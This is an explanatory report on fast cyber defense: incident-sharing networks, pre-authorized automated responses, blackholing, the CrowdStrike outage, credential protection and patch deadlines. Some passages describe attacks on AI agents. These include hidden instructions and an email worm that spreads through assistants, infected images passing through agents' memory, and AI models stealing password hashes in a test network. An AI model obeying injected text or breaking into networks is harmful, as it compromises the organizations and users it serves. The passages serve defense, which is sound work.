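Descriptions of behavior should last longest, because an agent can write new commands for each network but still has to find a powerful account and copy the data out. But administrators also search networks and copy large numbers of files, so these rules will sometimes flag an employee. A machine can prove that a flaw exists but usually can't prove that someone means harm, so an incident-sharing network that deals with changing attacks needs flaw-based warnings where there is a flaw, and corroboration for most other warnings.

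### Signals between companies and between AI agents

Companies now have a common standard for one kind of fast warning. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which writes standards for online logins, approved three specifications for sending security events between systems in real time. The Shared Signals Framework covers how the messages travel, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines event types for it, including changes to a login session (OpenID Foundation, *Shared Signals Working Group*).

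If a company's login service discovers that someone has stolen an employee's password, it can notify the email, payroll and file-storage services that accept the same login, and each can end the employee's session at once. These signals cover stolen accounts, which Vigilante's alerts cannot. The sender signs each message, so the receiver can verify who sent it, though not that the password was stolen. Weak evidence is acceptable because a false alarm only makes the employee log in again. The services need to have set up a connection beforehand, so these signals suit a company and its suppliers better than a group of competitors.

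For AI agents, the closest equivalent is the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 technology organizations, announced on 4 August 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE could also publish detection rules, machine-readable policies and reusable tests, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Its proposed time limits include 72 hours for notifying customers, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, so it would not be quick at first.

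A reusable test would work much like a self-certifying alert, because a member could run it on its own agent to see whether it misbehaves. But an agent may not react the same way every time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster's publication that agents' failures are often "behavioral and non-deterministic, with no signature to match". If a hidden instruction fools an agent in one attempt out of ten, a receiver who replays it ten times has a 35 percent chance of seeing nothing and discarding a true warning. Thirty replays would reduce that chance to about 4 percent.

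Other researchers have tried to protect groups of agents by spreading the defense like an infection. *Cowpox* (2025) deals with attacks like the one Gu and colleagues simulated, in which a manipulated image passes from one agent's memory to the next. Between 1 and 16 special agents look for infected images. When one finds an infected image, it can turn it into a harmless "cure" that other agents retrieve as readily as the infected one. The cure then spreads through the group, and agents with it in memory do not become infected. In the experiments, performance fell sharply during the attack and then recovered, and the cure appeared earlier when there were more special agents.

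The cure multiplies as it spreads, like the repairs that Shakkottai and Srikant modeled. However, ordinary agents seem to accept it without any check, by the same route that let the attack in. An attacker could presumably use that route again to send a new harmful image, which the agents could not tell from a cure.

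## Responses authorized in advance

A bank that trusts a warning still has to decide whether to act on it, and in the credit union example that took 95 minutes. Real companies can take much longer. MalwareTech describes alerts that can take days to pass from an analyst to a formal review and then to other departments. Some companies leave stolen passwords working because changing them might interrupt a service.

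A pre-authorized response is a protective action whose trigger, scope and owner people agree on beforehand, so that no one has to approve it during the attack. Antivirus software has worked this way for decades, deleting files without asking. *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 2018) points out that many companies insist that their own staff review every block, yet let a vendor's product take the same actions without knowing how it decides.

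A complete rule has six parts. The last column shows how the bank might have written one for the fake payroll page.

| Part | What people settle beforehand | The bank's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The evidence that starts the action | The ISAC's feed lists a domain less than a week old |
| Action | What the software does | Web and mail filters block the domain |
| Scope | What the action may touch | That domain only, and never one on the list of suppliers |
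| Owner | Who answers for the result | The head of security operations |
| Expiry | When the action lapses | After 72 hours, unless an analyst renews it |
| Undo | Who can reverse it, and how | Any analyst on shift, with one command |

Under this rule the bank would have blocked the page after 300 minutes instead of 410. The analyst would still have phoned the payroll company, but after blocking the page. If the domain had turned out to be genuine, employees would have lost access to it for about as long as the phone call took.

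### Cutting off a machine or an account

Defender, Microsoft's security software, can automatically disconnect a computer from the network. Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where an employee opened a malicious file. The second stage of the attack ran at 09:23:20, and two detectors raised alerts within the same second. By 09:25:02 the software had compared the alerts and selected isolation as the response, and by 09:25:28 the machine could connect only to Defender's servers. The response took 128 seconds, 102 of which were spent analyzing the alerts.

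That is fast enough to beat an intruder who breaks out in 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average, though not the one who took 27 seconds. But the 128 seconds start at the first alert, and the employee may have opened the file up to 53 minutes before that. Microsoft also picked this case to promote a new feature.

The isolation covers only machines involved in the incident and ends automatically after a set time, though security staff can lift it sooner. Defender can also disable a compromised account, or have protected machines refuse connections from it. In August 2023, according to Microsoft, Defender contained a stolen account at a medical research lab. The first sign of that attack came at about 4 a.m. on a Friday, when few labs have anyone awake to approve a response.

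Microsoft claims at least 99 percent precision for these containment actions, meaning that at most one in a hundred targets something harmless. A detector can be that precise and still miss most attacks if it acts only on the most obvious ones.

### Discarding traffic at the victim's request

In a denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a victim with traffic until its connection fails. The victim's network can ask neighboring networks to discard all traffic addressed to the machine under attack, which operators call blackholing. This takes that machine offline but protects the others that share the connection.

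*BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard label for requests that a neighboring network discard traffic to an address under attack. The two networks must agree to use the label before either sends a request. A network may name only addresses it is authorized to announce, and should name as few as possible, typically one. The receiving network should not pass the request on. These conditions largely remove the problem of false warnings, because an honest network can only take its own addresses offline, so its neighbor doesn't need to check whether the attack is real.

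Blackholing requests often take effect quickly. Jonker, Pras and colleagues (2018), in *A First Joint Look at DoS Attacks and BGP Blackholing in the Wild*, compared 28 million attacks from March 2015 to March 2018 with public routing records and found blackholing in 456,000 of them (1.6 percent). Blackholing began within a minute of the attack's start in 44 percent of those cases and within ten minutes in 84 percent, which suggests that software sent the requests.

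Networks were slower to remove blocks than to impose them. For the type of attack whose end the researchers could measure, a quarter of the blocks were still in place three hours after the attack stopped, and 3.9 percent lasted more than a day longer than the attack, keeping victims disconnected when the attacker no longer was doing so. In one of the two data sets, about 13 percent of the blackholed attacks had an estimated strength of 3 megabits a second or less, roughly what one video stream uses. The estimate is a lower bound, so some of those attacks were probably stronger, but it raises the possibility that an attacker can make a victim disconnect itself with very little traffic.

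Blackholing also works less well than its speed suggests. *Down the Black Hole* (Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues, 2019) examined 104 days of requests at a large European exchange point, where hundreds of networks swap traffic. On average, a request stopped only half of the unwanted traffic, because each network decides for itself whether to honor a request and some kept delivering. Only a third of the 34,000 blackholing events coincided with signs of an attack. Once other networks discard the traffic, the victim can no longer see the attack, so it has to lift the block periodically to check whether the attack has ended. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) found that, at another exchange, victims had requested blackholing for only 3.8 percent of attacks.

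A newer standard, *Distributed Denial-of-Service Open Threat Signaling (DOTS) Signal Channel Specification*, by Boucadair, Shallow and Reddy.K, lets a victim's system ask a provider's server for protection, which may mean filtering the traffic instead of discarding all of it. Each request expires after a set time unless the victim renews it. A victim can also file a request in advance that takes effect only if the flood cuts the victim's link to the provider.

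### Playbooks that software can run

A playbook is a written plan for responding to an attack. Most are meant for people to follow, but OASIS, which maintains STIX and TAXII, has published two standards that let software carry them out.

OpenC2 is a language for single commands. A command names an action, such as "deny" or "contain", and a target, such as a network address. It can also specify what kind of device should act and for how long. Firewalls from different manufacturers can carry out the same command if each has software to translate it.

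CACAO describes whole playbooks. A step can depend on a condition, lead to different next steps on success and failure, wait for a person, or contain an OpenC2 command. A playbook can also include its author, the period when it is valid, a digital signature, and a score from 0 to 100 for how much it is likely to disrupt the organization that runs it.

An ISAC could therefore send a response playbook along with an indicator. A member might agree beforehand to run any playbook signed by the ISAC with a disruption score below 10, and to send the rest to an analyst. But the sender assigns the score without knowing the member's network. The signature proves only who sent the playbook, and the member still has to authorize its use.

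### What approval costs

The best measurements of such a system come from two pilots that linked ISAC feeds to automatic responses, both run with the Johns Hopkins laboratory. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) describes one with FS-ISAC and three financial institutions. Software at FS-ISAC gave each indicator that members emailed a score from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant a known harmless address, 1 meant undetermined, 2 meant one other source confirmed the threat, and 3 meant several did. At each institution, other software checked the indicator against lists of approved addresses, searched 30 days of logs for contact with it, and prepared a ticket for an analyst.

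| Step | By hand | Automated, with a person approving |
|---|---|---|
| Score and publish the indicator | 5 hours 49 minutes | 1 minute |
| Start the response | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Finish the response and close the ticket | 10 minutes | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| Total | 9 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The last step became much slower because an analyst had to approve and close every ticket, and tickets waited about three hours in the queue. This wait made up nearly all the remaining time.

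In a second pilot, Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County tested full automation with the Multi-State ISAC. CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* reports that the time from first identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from an average of three days to about three minutes. When a person still had to approve each block, it took about eight hours, according to StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states’ response times to minutes*. One state blocked nearly 500,000 attacks this way, 56 percent of them on the day the indicator first appeared. That total probably includes every attempted connection, so it is a poor measure of how many serious intrusions the feed prevented. The same-day share is more useful, and it fits the earlier finding that an indicator loses about half its value in a day.

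These figures come from organizations that designed or paid for the system. The pilots also timed only the later steps. At the credit union, 220 of the 410 minutes had passed before the ISAC received the email. Smaller organizations would struggle to reproduce the results, because most security teams that have the software are large.

Both pilots relied on what JHU/APL calls low-regret actions, which do little harm if the warning is wrong. The laboratory recommends automating these even when the evidence is weak. Its example is blocking a suspicious address that nobody in the company has tried to contact, which some participants in the FS-ISAC pilot did. Limiting the block to such addresses makes it safe, but it also excludes the most urgent cases, where an employee has already visited the address. Those cases went to a person, which is reasonable because someone also has to find out what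 the employee typed there.

The laboratory wants people to oversee any action that could do serious harm, such as taking a vital website offline. If the threat is also unconfirmed, the laboratory advises against automating the action until someone has investigated.

### The decision rule

Benefit and regret can be put into numbers. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C the cost of acting when it is not, and L the loss that acting prevents when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when

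p > C / (C + L)

The difficulty is that p is usually much lower than people expect. Take a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and flags 0.1 percent of harmless events, on a network with one attack in every 100,000 events. Among 100,000 events it flags the attack 99 percent of the time, and it also flags about 100 harmless events. So

p = 0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 alerts are false, although the detector is very good. The reason is that attacks are so rare.

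Acting on such an alert can still make sense. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, and isolating it during a real attack saves $100,000, the threshold is 100 / 100,100, or about 0.1 percent, and p is ten times higher. Over 100,000 events, the company spends about $10,000 on mistaken isolations and saves about $99,000 on average, so it does better by acting on these alerts than by waiting for certainty.

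If mistakenly shutting down a hospital's network would cost $10 million and an attack would cost $50 million, the threshold for a shutdown is 17 percent, far above 1 percent. The dollar figures leave out the harm to patients whose treatment is delayed, which reconnecting the network can't undo.

If a second detector flags the same event, p rises from 1 percent to about 91 percent, provided that the detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If both detectors come from the same vendor, they probably make the same mistakes, and the second alert adds much less. A shared warning can help even if it contains no indicator. If an ISAC reports that a campaign is under way and one event in 1,000 is now an attack, a single alert from the original detector has a p of about 50 percent. A member could authorize in advance a lower threshold for isolating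 laptops during such a warning.

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but often someone could check the alert first. L should then include only the loss that occurs while waiting for that person. If an intruder needs 15 hours, a ten-minute check adds almost no loss, so automating a harmful action is hard to justify. A worm that needs only ten minutes would do nearly all its damage during the same check. A hospital can also take a partial measure, such as disconnecting one ward.

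*Optimal Cost, Collaborative and Distributed Response to Zero-Day Worms*, by Cheetancheri, Agosta and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to a service that may be exposed to an unknown worm. Cooperating machines pass one another a running estimate of how likely a worm is, and each decides for itself whether to stop its service. In the simplest case, a machine should stop when the probability of infection multiplied by the cost of running while infected exceeds the cost of stopping, which in their model is the same whether or not there is a worm. This matches the rule above if L is the loss avoided minus the cost of the action.

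The machines can also resume on their own after stopping. In one worked example, running an infected machine costs twice as much as stopping it, and the sensor raises a false alarm 20 percent of the time. The best policy is to stop after one bad reading and resume if the next one is good. In some scenarios, the lowest-cost choice was to keep running and risk infection.

### When the channel itself fails

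The formula counts each mistake separately, so a hundred wrong isolations cost a hundred times $100. But a shared channel can trigger the same wrong isolation everywhere at once. A help desk can reconnect one laptop in ten minutes but not 10,000 in a morning, and the company may have to stop work in the meantime. C then grows much faster than the number of machines.

That happened in the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. The company sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC to help its software recognize a recent attack technique. The file referred to 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. By the time CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected.

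CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair those machines, because many crashed at each restart before they could download the corrected version. Staff had to start many of them by hand in a recovery mode and delete the file, and encrypted computers needed a separate key. CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 25 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, ten days after the error.

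CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution applied to detection data, which went to everyone at once because it had to be quick. The strongest objection to pre-authorized responses is that sending data to everyone at once, which makes the channel useful against a fast attack, also made the failure so large. Every additional step an ISAC automates would create a similar risk for its members, and the ISAC leaders who doubted automation had reason to worry about trust.

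Nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that fast updates have stopped, so the objection does not show that the channel did more harm than good. But the benefit would have to be large to outweigh the harm, because Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

### Attackers who set off the defense

An attacker who knows what triggers a pre-authorized response can cause it. The calculation of p relies on a detector's past error rate, and it fails when someone deliberately produces events that look like attacks.

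Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tested Microsoft Defender's automatic containment by imitating an intruder working through several of the 18 user accounts on a test network. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Defender disabled all 18, including the administrator's, and nobody could manage the network. A large company might not lose every account, and the attacker needs some access first. But an intruder who has that access can use the defense to lock out the people trying to remove them.

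Enriquez also describes a real incident from the spring of 2025, in which an employee typed a password into a phishing page. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The response was correct, but the company's analysts didn't know Defender had made these changes. They thought an attacker was spreading through the network and called in senior managers.

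Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on, because even a few more minutes can make an attack much worse. Customers can exclude particular accounts, but an excluded administrator's account is the one an attacker would most like to steal. A common compromise is to exclude an emergency account that staff never use in daily work and keep its credentials locked away offline.

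Attackers can also exploit a network's feeds, rather than a company's own detector, by planting false indicators. They can report a rival's domain as malicious, or write malware that also contacts a popular website, hoping that analysis software will list the site as part of the attack. A member that automatically blocks every entry would then cut its own staff off from the site. King and colleagues warn of a similar danger in blackholing, because anyone who can insert a false request into the routing system can take a victim offline without flooding it with traffic.

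An attacker can also choose a target that is hard to protect without disrupting legitimate use. A rule that blocks a channel whenever a worm appears on it would have done little harm against Slammer. On the channels for web pages or domain name lookups, the same rule would give an attacker an easy way to shut down the service, and *Slammer Worm Dissection* notes that the block could do more harm than the worm.

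### Keeping a wrong action small

Several precautions reduce the damage, and each costs some speed or coverage.

**Staged rollout.** If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1 percent of machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, and the crashes would have been visible within minutes. CrowdStrike later promised to release detection data in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive it. A 15-minute pause between stages would hardly matter against an AI agent whose attack takes 15 hours, but Slammer would have finished spreading before the pause ended. Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode, where they record the actions they would have taken but don't take them. This catches many errors before a detector is needed, without slowing the response to an attack.

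Software should use reversible actions where possible, such as disconnecting, suspending or quarantining. Staff can reconnect an isolated laptop in seconds, but they may not be able to recover a deleted file. The July 2024 failure shows that the undo command must reach a machine even if the action has broken it.

**Expiry.** The blackholes that outlasted their attacks show why an action needs an end date, but the date can also come too soon. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an AI system that defends networks, discusses a stolen password that software cannot safely change because many services depend on it. Lifting the restriction early lets the attacker back in with the same password, while keeping it indefinitely makes the network harder to run. The software cannot resolve this by itself, so it has to hand the problem to a person and provide enough information to finish the job. The system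 should therefore alert the owner some time before an action expires.

**Local veto.** *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026), which tested a system that automatically rebuilds compromised software, concludes that people will trust such tools only if people stay in control. A supervisor must be able to switch the system immediately to recording only, or return it to an approved configuration. A veto also reduces coverage. Networks at the European exchange could refuse blackholing requests, and half of the unwanted traffic got through.

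**Limits on scope.** A rule might isolate at most 20 machines an hour, then stop and call someone. In Enriquez's test, a limit of three accounts would have let the administrators keep working unless their accounts were among the first three. But a real worm would soon exceed such a limit, and an attacker could use it up with decoys. Limits make more sense for actions that take away something people need than for blocking addresses that nobody uses.

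### Who may authorize an action, and who pays

A company can authorize actions on its own systems, but not on anyone else's without their consent. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, even to remove malware. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as passed, let companies take defensive measures on their own systems, and on another organization's with its written consent. It did not cover measures that destroy or substantially harm the systems of others who have not consented.

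An ISAC can therefore recommend a block, but each member's software must carry it out under the member's own rule, unless the member has signed an agreement letting the center act. Customers give security vendors this consent in their contracts, and neighboring networks do the same for blackholing. A government can sometimes act without the owner's consent if a court allows it. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas authorized the FBI to delete attackers' tools from hundreds of US mail servers whose owners had not removed them.

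The organization that acts usually pays for errors. The 2015 act protected organizations from lawsuits over sharing an indicator, but not over damage from acting on one. If the bank blocked the real payroll company because of an ISAC's mistake, the bank would bear its own losses, and any compensation for the payroll company would depend on contracts and on whether someone had been negligent.

Contracts tend to protect the vendor. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike failure and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. Delta sued, arguing among other things that it had turned off automatic updates and received the file anyway. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, to which the cap may not apply. The trespass claim depends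 on what the customer had authorized, so a vague agreement is a legal risk for the vendor too. Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion in losses.

This division of costs makes companies more reluctant to block than is best for the network. A company bears the full cost of a mistaken block but only part of the damage if it hesitates and becomes infected. Suppose an attack on one laptop costs its owner $5,000 and the owner's business partners $95,000. If isolating the laptop by mistake costs $100, the threshold is 0.1 percent for the group but about 2 percent for the owner. If p is 1 percent, the owner does nothing, although isolating the laptop would be better for the group. Members could correct this by agreeing to share the cost of mistakes made while following the ISAC's rules.

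## Defenses that need no warning

Even a pre-authorized response has to wait until a detector or another victim notices the attack. A local defense is already in place when the attack arrives and needs no message. The credit union's employees, for example, could have logged in to the payroll service with passkeys instead of passwords. A passkey is a secret that stays on the employee's device, and the browser uses it only at the web address where the employee created it. The criminals' page had a different address, so if the payroll service had stopped accepting passwords, the clerk would have had no login to give away and the 410 minutes would not have mattered.

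### Four kinds of local defense

A local defense can remove what the attacker wants, remove the paths to it, slow the attack down, or block by default anything nobody has approved. Passkeys do the first, because they leave no password to steal.

Two common measures remove paths that an attack could use to spread. Segmentation divides a company's network into parts with firewalls between them, and least privilege gives each account only the access its user needs. An intruder who takes over a clerk's laptop can then reach few other machines and open few files.

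A rate limit slows an attack by capping how many new machines a computer may contact in a given time. Most computers contact few new machines in a minute, while a machine infected with Slammer tried thousands of addresses a second. A low cap can therefore slow the worm without affecting most users.

Refusing by default means blocking all traffic or software except what someone has approved. ClickFix pages, for example, show a fake error and tell the visitor to fix it by pasting code into PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a company doesn't let ordinary employees open PowerShell, that attack fails on them however the attackers reword the error. Employees who need a new program have to wait for approval, but someone makes that decision on an ordinary working day rather than during an attack.

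### Stealing a password hash

Hutchins argues in MalwareTech that measures like these make the attacker's speed irrelevant, using credential theft as the example. A ransomware gang usually starts with one machine and needs a more powerful account before it can lock the rest of the network. When someone logs in to a Windows computer remotely, the computer often keeps a hash of their password in the memory of a process called LSASS until they log off. An intruder who copies the hash can often log in as that person. IT staff often use powerful accounts to log in to employees' computers and fix problems, so the intruder may only have to wait.

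Most companies rely on detection software to recognize the theft and on someone to lock the account before the intruder uses it. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, so a company that takes half an hour is too slow to stop the average attacker.

Credential Guard, the Windows feature that Hutchins recommends, moves the hashes into a separate process outside the ordinary operating system, where the intruder can't read them. It works equally well whether the intruder needs 27 seconds or a week. The failed attempt still sets off the detection software, which can isolate the machine.

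Credential Guard does not protect accounts that exist only on one machine, and many companies set up every computer with the same local administrator password. An intruder who steals that password's hash can log in to any of those computers that allow remote logins. Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) gives each machine a different password. Hutchins also recommends firewall rules that keep employees' computers from connecting to one another, which they rarely need to do, and says that accounts with control of the whole network should never log in to an employee's computer. This last rule is especially important because Credential Guard does not protect the central store of hashes on the server that manages accounts, the kind of server the AI agent in Argentina stole from.

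Hutchins suggests testing these defenses by assuming that someone has already broken in. Hired testers start with a workstation or an employee's login and try to reach something a criminal would want, such as valuable data. The company passes if its standing defenses and automatic rules stop the testers before an analyst has to.

Hutchins does not measure how many attacks these measures prevent. The argument rests on how the attack works, and it is convincing for the single step of copying a hash. It is weaker for a whole attack, since a fast agent can test more routes than a person in the same time and is more likely to find one that the company forgot. The two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network were trying to get an administrator's hash, and AISI had switched Credential Guard off. With it on, the models would have needed another way in. They might have found one, but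 the search would probably have taken longer than 15 hours and given a security team more to notice.

Many companies have not taken these steps. Hutchins describes networks where many accounts have too much access and passwords are stored in ordinary files. Executives often consider such repairs slow, expensive and disruptive, so they buy monitoring instead, in the worst cases only to meet the requirements on an insurer's form.

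### A local limit and shared alerts together

Local and shared defenses can also support each other. Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues tested this in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* (2004) on a simulated network of 100 domains, each with ten machines behind a gateway. All 1,000 machines were vulnerable, and each run began with one infected. One worm guessed among about 65,000 addresses, trying 10, 100 or 1,000 per time step. A second picked about 90 percent of its targets inside its own domain. The researchers ran each combination of worm and defense ten times, for 600 runs in all.

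The local defense was a rate limit. Each gateway let a machine contact at most ten outside addresses per time step and dropped further attempts, but it did not restrict contacts inside the domain. The shared defense was a version of the Friends protocol, in which a gateway starts blocking once its partners have sent it enough warnings.

Against the fastest random worm, the gateways that only shared alerts began coordinated blocking after about 80 percent of the machines were infected. The rate limit alone delayed the worm considerably but didn't stop it. With both defenses, the worm never gained a significant foothold.

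The susceptible-infected model explains the result. With 1,000 vulnerable machines among 65,000 addresses, an infected machine that tries 1,000 addresses finds about 15 victims in its first step. Without the limit, the worm infects half the vulnerable machines in about three steps, before the gateways have exchanged enough warnings. The limit lets only ten of the 1,000 attempts leave the domain, so an infected machine finds about 0.15 outside victims per step. By a rough calculation, the worm then needs around 25 steps to infect half the machines, so the gateways can exchange warnings while most of the network is still clean.

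If every machine vulnerable to Slammer had been limited to contacting ten new addresses a second, the worm would have spread about 400 times more slowly. In the model, it would have reached half its victims after ten and a half hours instead of a minute and a half. The credit union's 410-minute warning would have arrived when about 2 percent of the machines were infected.

The combination did not help against every worm.

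| Worm | Attempts per step | Limit alone | Alerts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | Delayed it | Too late | Worked |
| Random | 100 | Delayed it | Worked | Worked partly |
| Random | 10 | No effect | Worked partly | Worked partly |
| Mostly local | 1,000 | Almost no effect | Worked | Worked |
| Mostly local | 100 | Almost no effect | Worked | Worked partly |
| Mostly local | 10 | Almost no effect | Worked partly | Worked partly |

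*Results when each gateway exchanged alerts within a group of 25, a quarter of all gateways.*

The limit does not affect a slow worm, which never exceeds it. A mostly local worm sends only about a tenth of its attempts through the gateway and can infect its neighbors freely. Segmentation inside the domain would help against the local worm, but the simulation did not include it.

At medium speed the limit even interfered with the shared defense. A gateway keeps blocking only while attacks or warnings continue to arrive, and the limit suppressed some of the attempts that would have kept the gateways active. But the limit also made the defense easier to set up. Without it, the best group size depended on the worm, which nobody knows in advance. The smallest groups worked best against the fastest random worm, and medium-sized groups worked best against the fastest local worm. With the limit,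 larger groups were consistently better, although they send more messages.

The simulation favored the defenders. Its gateways recognized every attack and it included no ordinary traffic, so it could not measure false alarms or the harm to users from dropping legitimate connections. Its network was also small, so a worm would need only about nine doublings to reach half of the 1,000 machines, compared with 16 for Slammer's victims.

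Another weakness of rate limits is that they mainly protect other people, because they restrict what a machine sends, not what it receives. If half of Slammer's victims had lacked a limit, the worm would have infected half of those unlimited machines in about three minutes, and they would have attacked everyone else at full speed. A company that pays for a limit and occasionally loses a legitimate connection because of it gains little unless others also use limits.

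A gateway that drops one machine's connections also cannot detect whether thirty other companies have the same problem. Porras and colleagues suggest that gateways could alert their partners whenever a machine exceeds the limit. Credential Guard could also trigger alerts, since a failed attempt to copy hashes is good evidence of an intruder. The first warning would then come from a company that had stopped or at least slowed the attack, rather than one that had already lost its data.

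IT-ISAC goes further and argues that no team can withstand attacks at today's speed on its own, because attackers freely trade tools, logins and access. As a sharing network, it has an interest in this conclusion. The simulation supports a narrower claim, that the local limit slows the worm and the alerts stop it.

### Patching on a deadline

A patch permanently removes a path that attackers could use. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal agencies how quickly to patch. One reason the agency gave was that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

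The deadline depends on whether strangers can reach the system over a public network, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers are already using), whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them full or only partial control of the software. The table condenses the 16 combinations in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* from CERT/CC, the coordination center that grew out of the first CERT at Carnegie Mellon.

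| Reachable from outside | Attack can be automated | Not listed, partial control | Not listed, full control | Listed, partial control | Listed, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days* |

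*\* The agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch.*

The directive gives an agency three days to fix a flaw in a system on the public internet if attackers could automate the attack and use it to take full control, even if nobody has reported one. An agency that takes the system off the public internet gets 60 days to fix the same flaw.

Most organizations are far slower than this. CISA officials cite Verizon's annual data breach study, which found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

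CISA hopes to free up time by letting agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency it studied, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline and that he expected such deadlines to be frequent. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They take full effect on 7 December 2026.

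Even three days may be too long, since most of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed came within 48 hours of the release of attack code. The directive allows for this by ordering a search for intruders in the most serious cases. Wiley Rein points out that it doesn't cover flaws with no patch or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

Both gaps appeared in October 2026, when researchers disclosed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 percent of websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to use them on 17 October, four days before any patch existed. CISA added the flaws to its list on 26 October and gave agencies until the 29th, twelve days after the first attempts.

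Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that owners had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet by 27 October. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline, which is crude but completely removes the attack path.

Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, decoy servers recorded successful attacks, but the mass exploitation that experts feared had not appeared. Owners who patched or disconnected their servers on the first day did not need to know which reports were true.

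### Limits on AI agents

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on AI-enabled attacks in August 2026. Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, reports that the letter lists excessive permissions and unpatched software among the weaknesses attackers are expected to target with AI. An organization's own AI agents can also have excessive permissions. If an agent can read every file and send messages to anyone, an attacker who slips it an instruction can use it to steal those files.

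The email worm that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated in 2024 needed an assistant that read messages from strangers and also sent mail by itself. If a person has to press "send" on the assistant's drafts, the message cannot spread on its own. This protection works even against wording that nobody has seen before, because it does not depend on recognizing the malicious text.

Suppose an infected assistant writes to 40 contacts, and a quarter of them use assistants that would obey the text. It infects ten others on average, and the worm grows quickly. If people have to approve each message and they stop 95 percent of the bad ones, it infects an average of 0.5 others and the outbreak dies out. But if they get so many requests that they approve a fifth of the bad messages without reading them, it infects two others and the worm keeps growing. With these invented numbers, the outbreak dies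 out only if people stop more than 90 percent of the bad messages.

Too many confirmation requests therefore undermine the protection and use up the time an agent is supposed to save. A company can require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo or that leave the organization, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. For other actions, it can restrict access and set rate limits, as it can for people and machines. An agent that sorts invoices does not need to read personnel files, and an agent that normally writes to five new people a day can have a limit of ten. As in the worm simulation, the limit would not stop a slow attack, or one that stays among colleagues who already write to each other.

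### Who is left exposed

Small organizations depend most on other people's warnings, because few have anyone monitoring their systems, and they also have the most trouble acting on those warnings. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that very large organizations were patching PHP2Shell immediately, while small and medium businesses without a security budget would suffer most.

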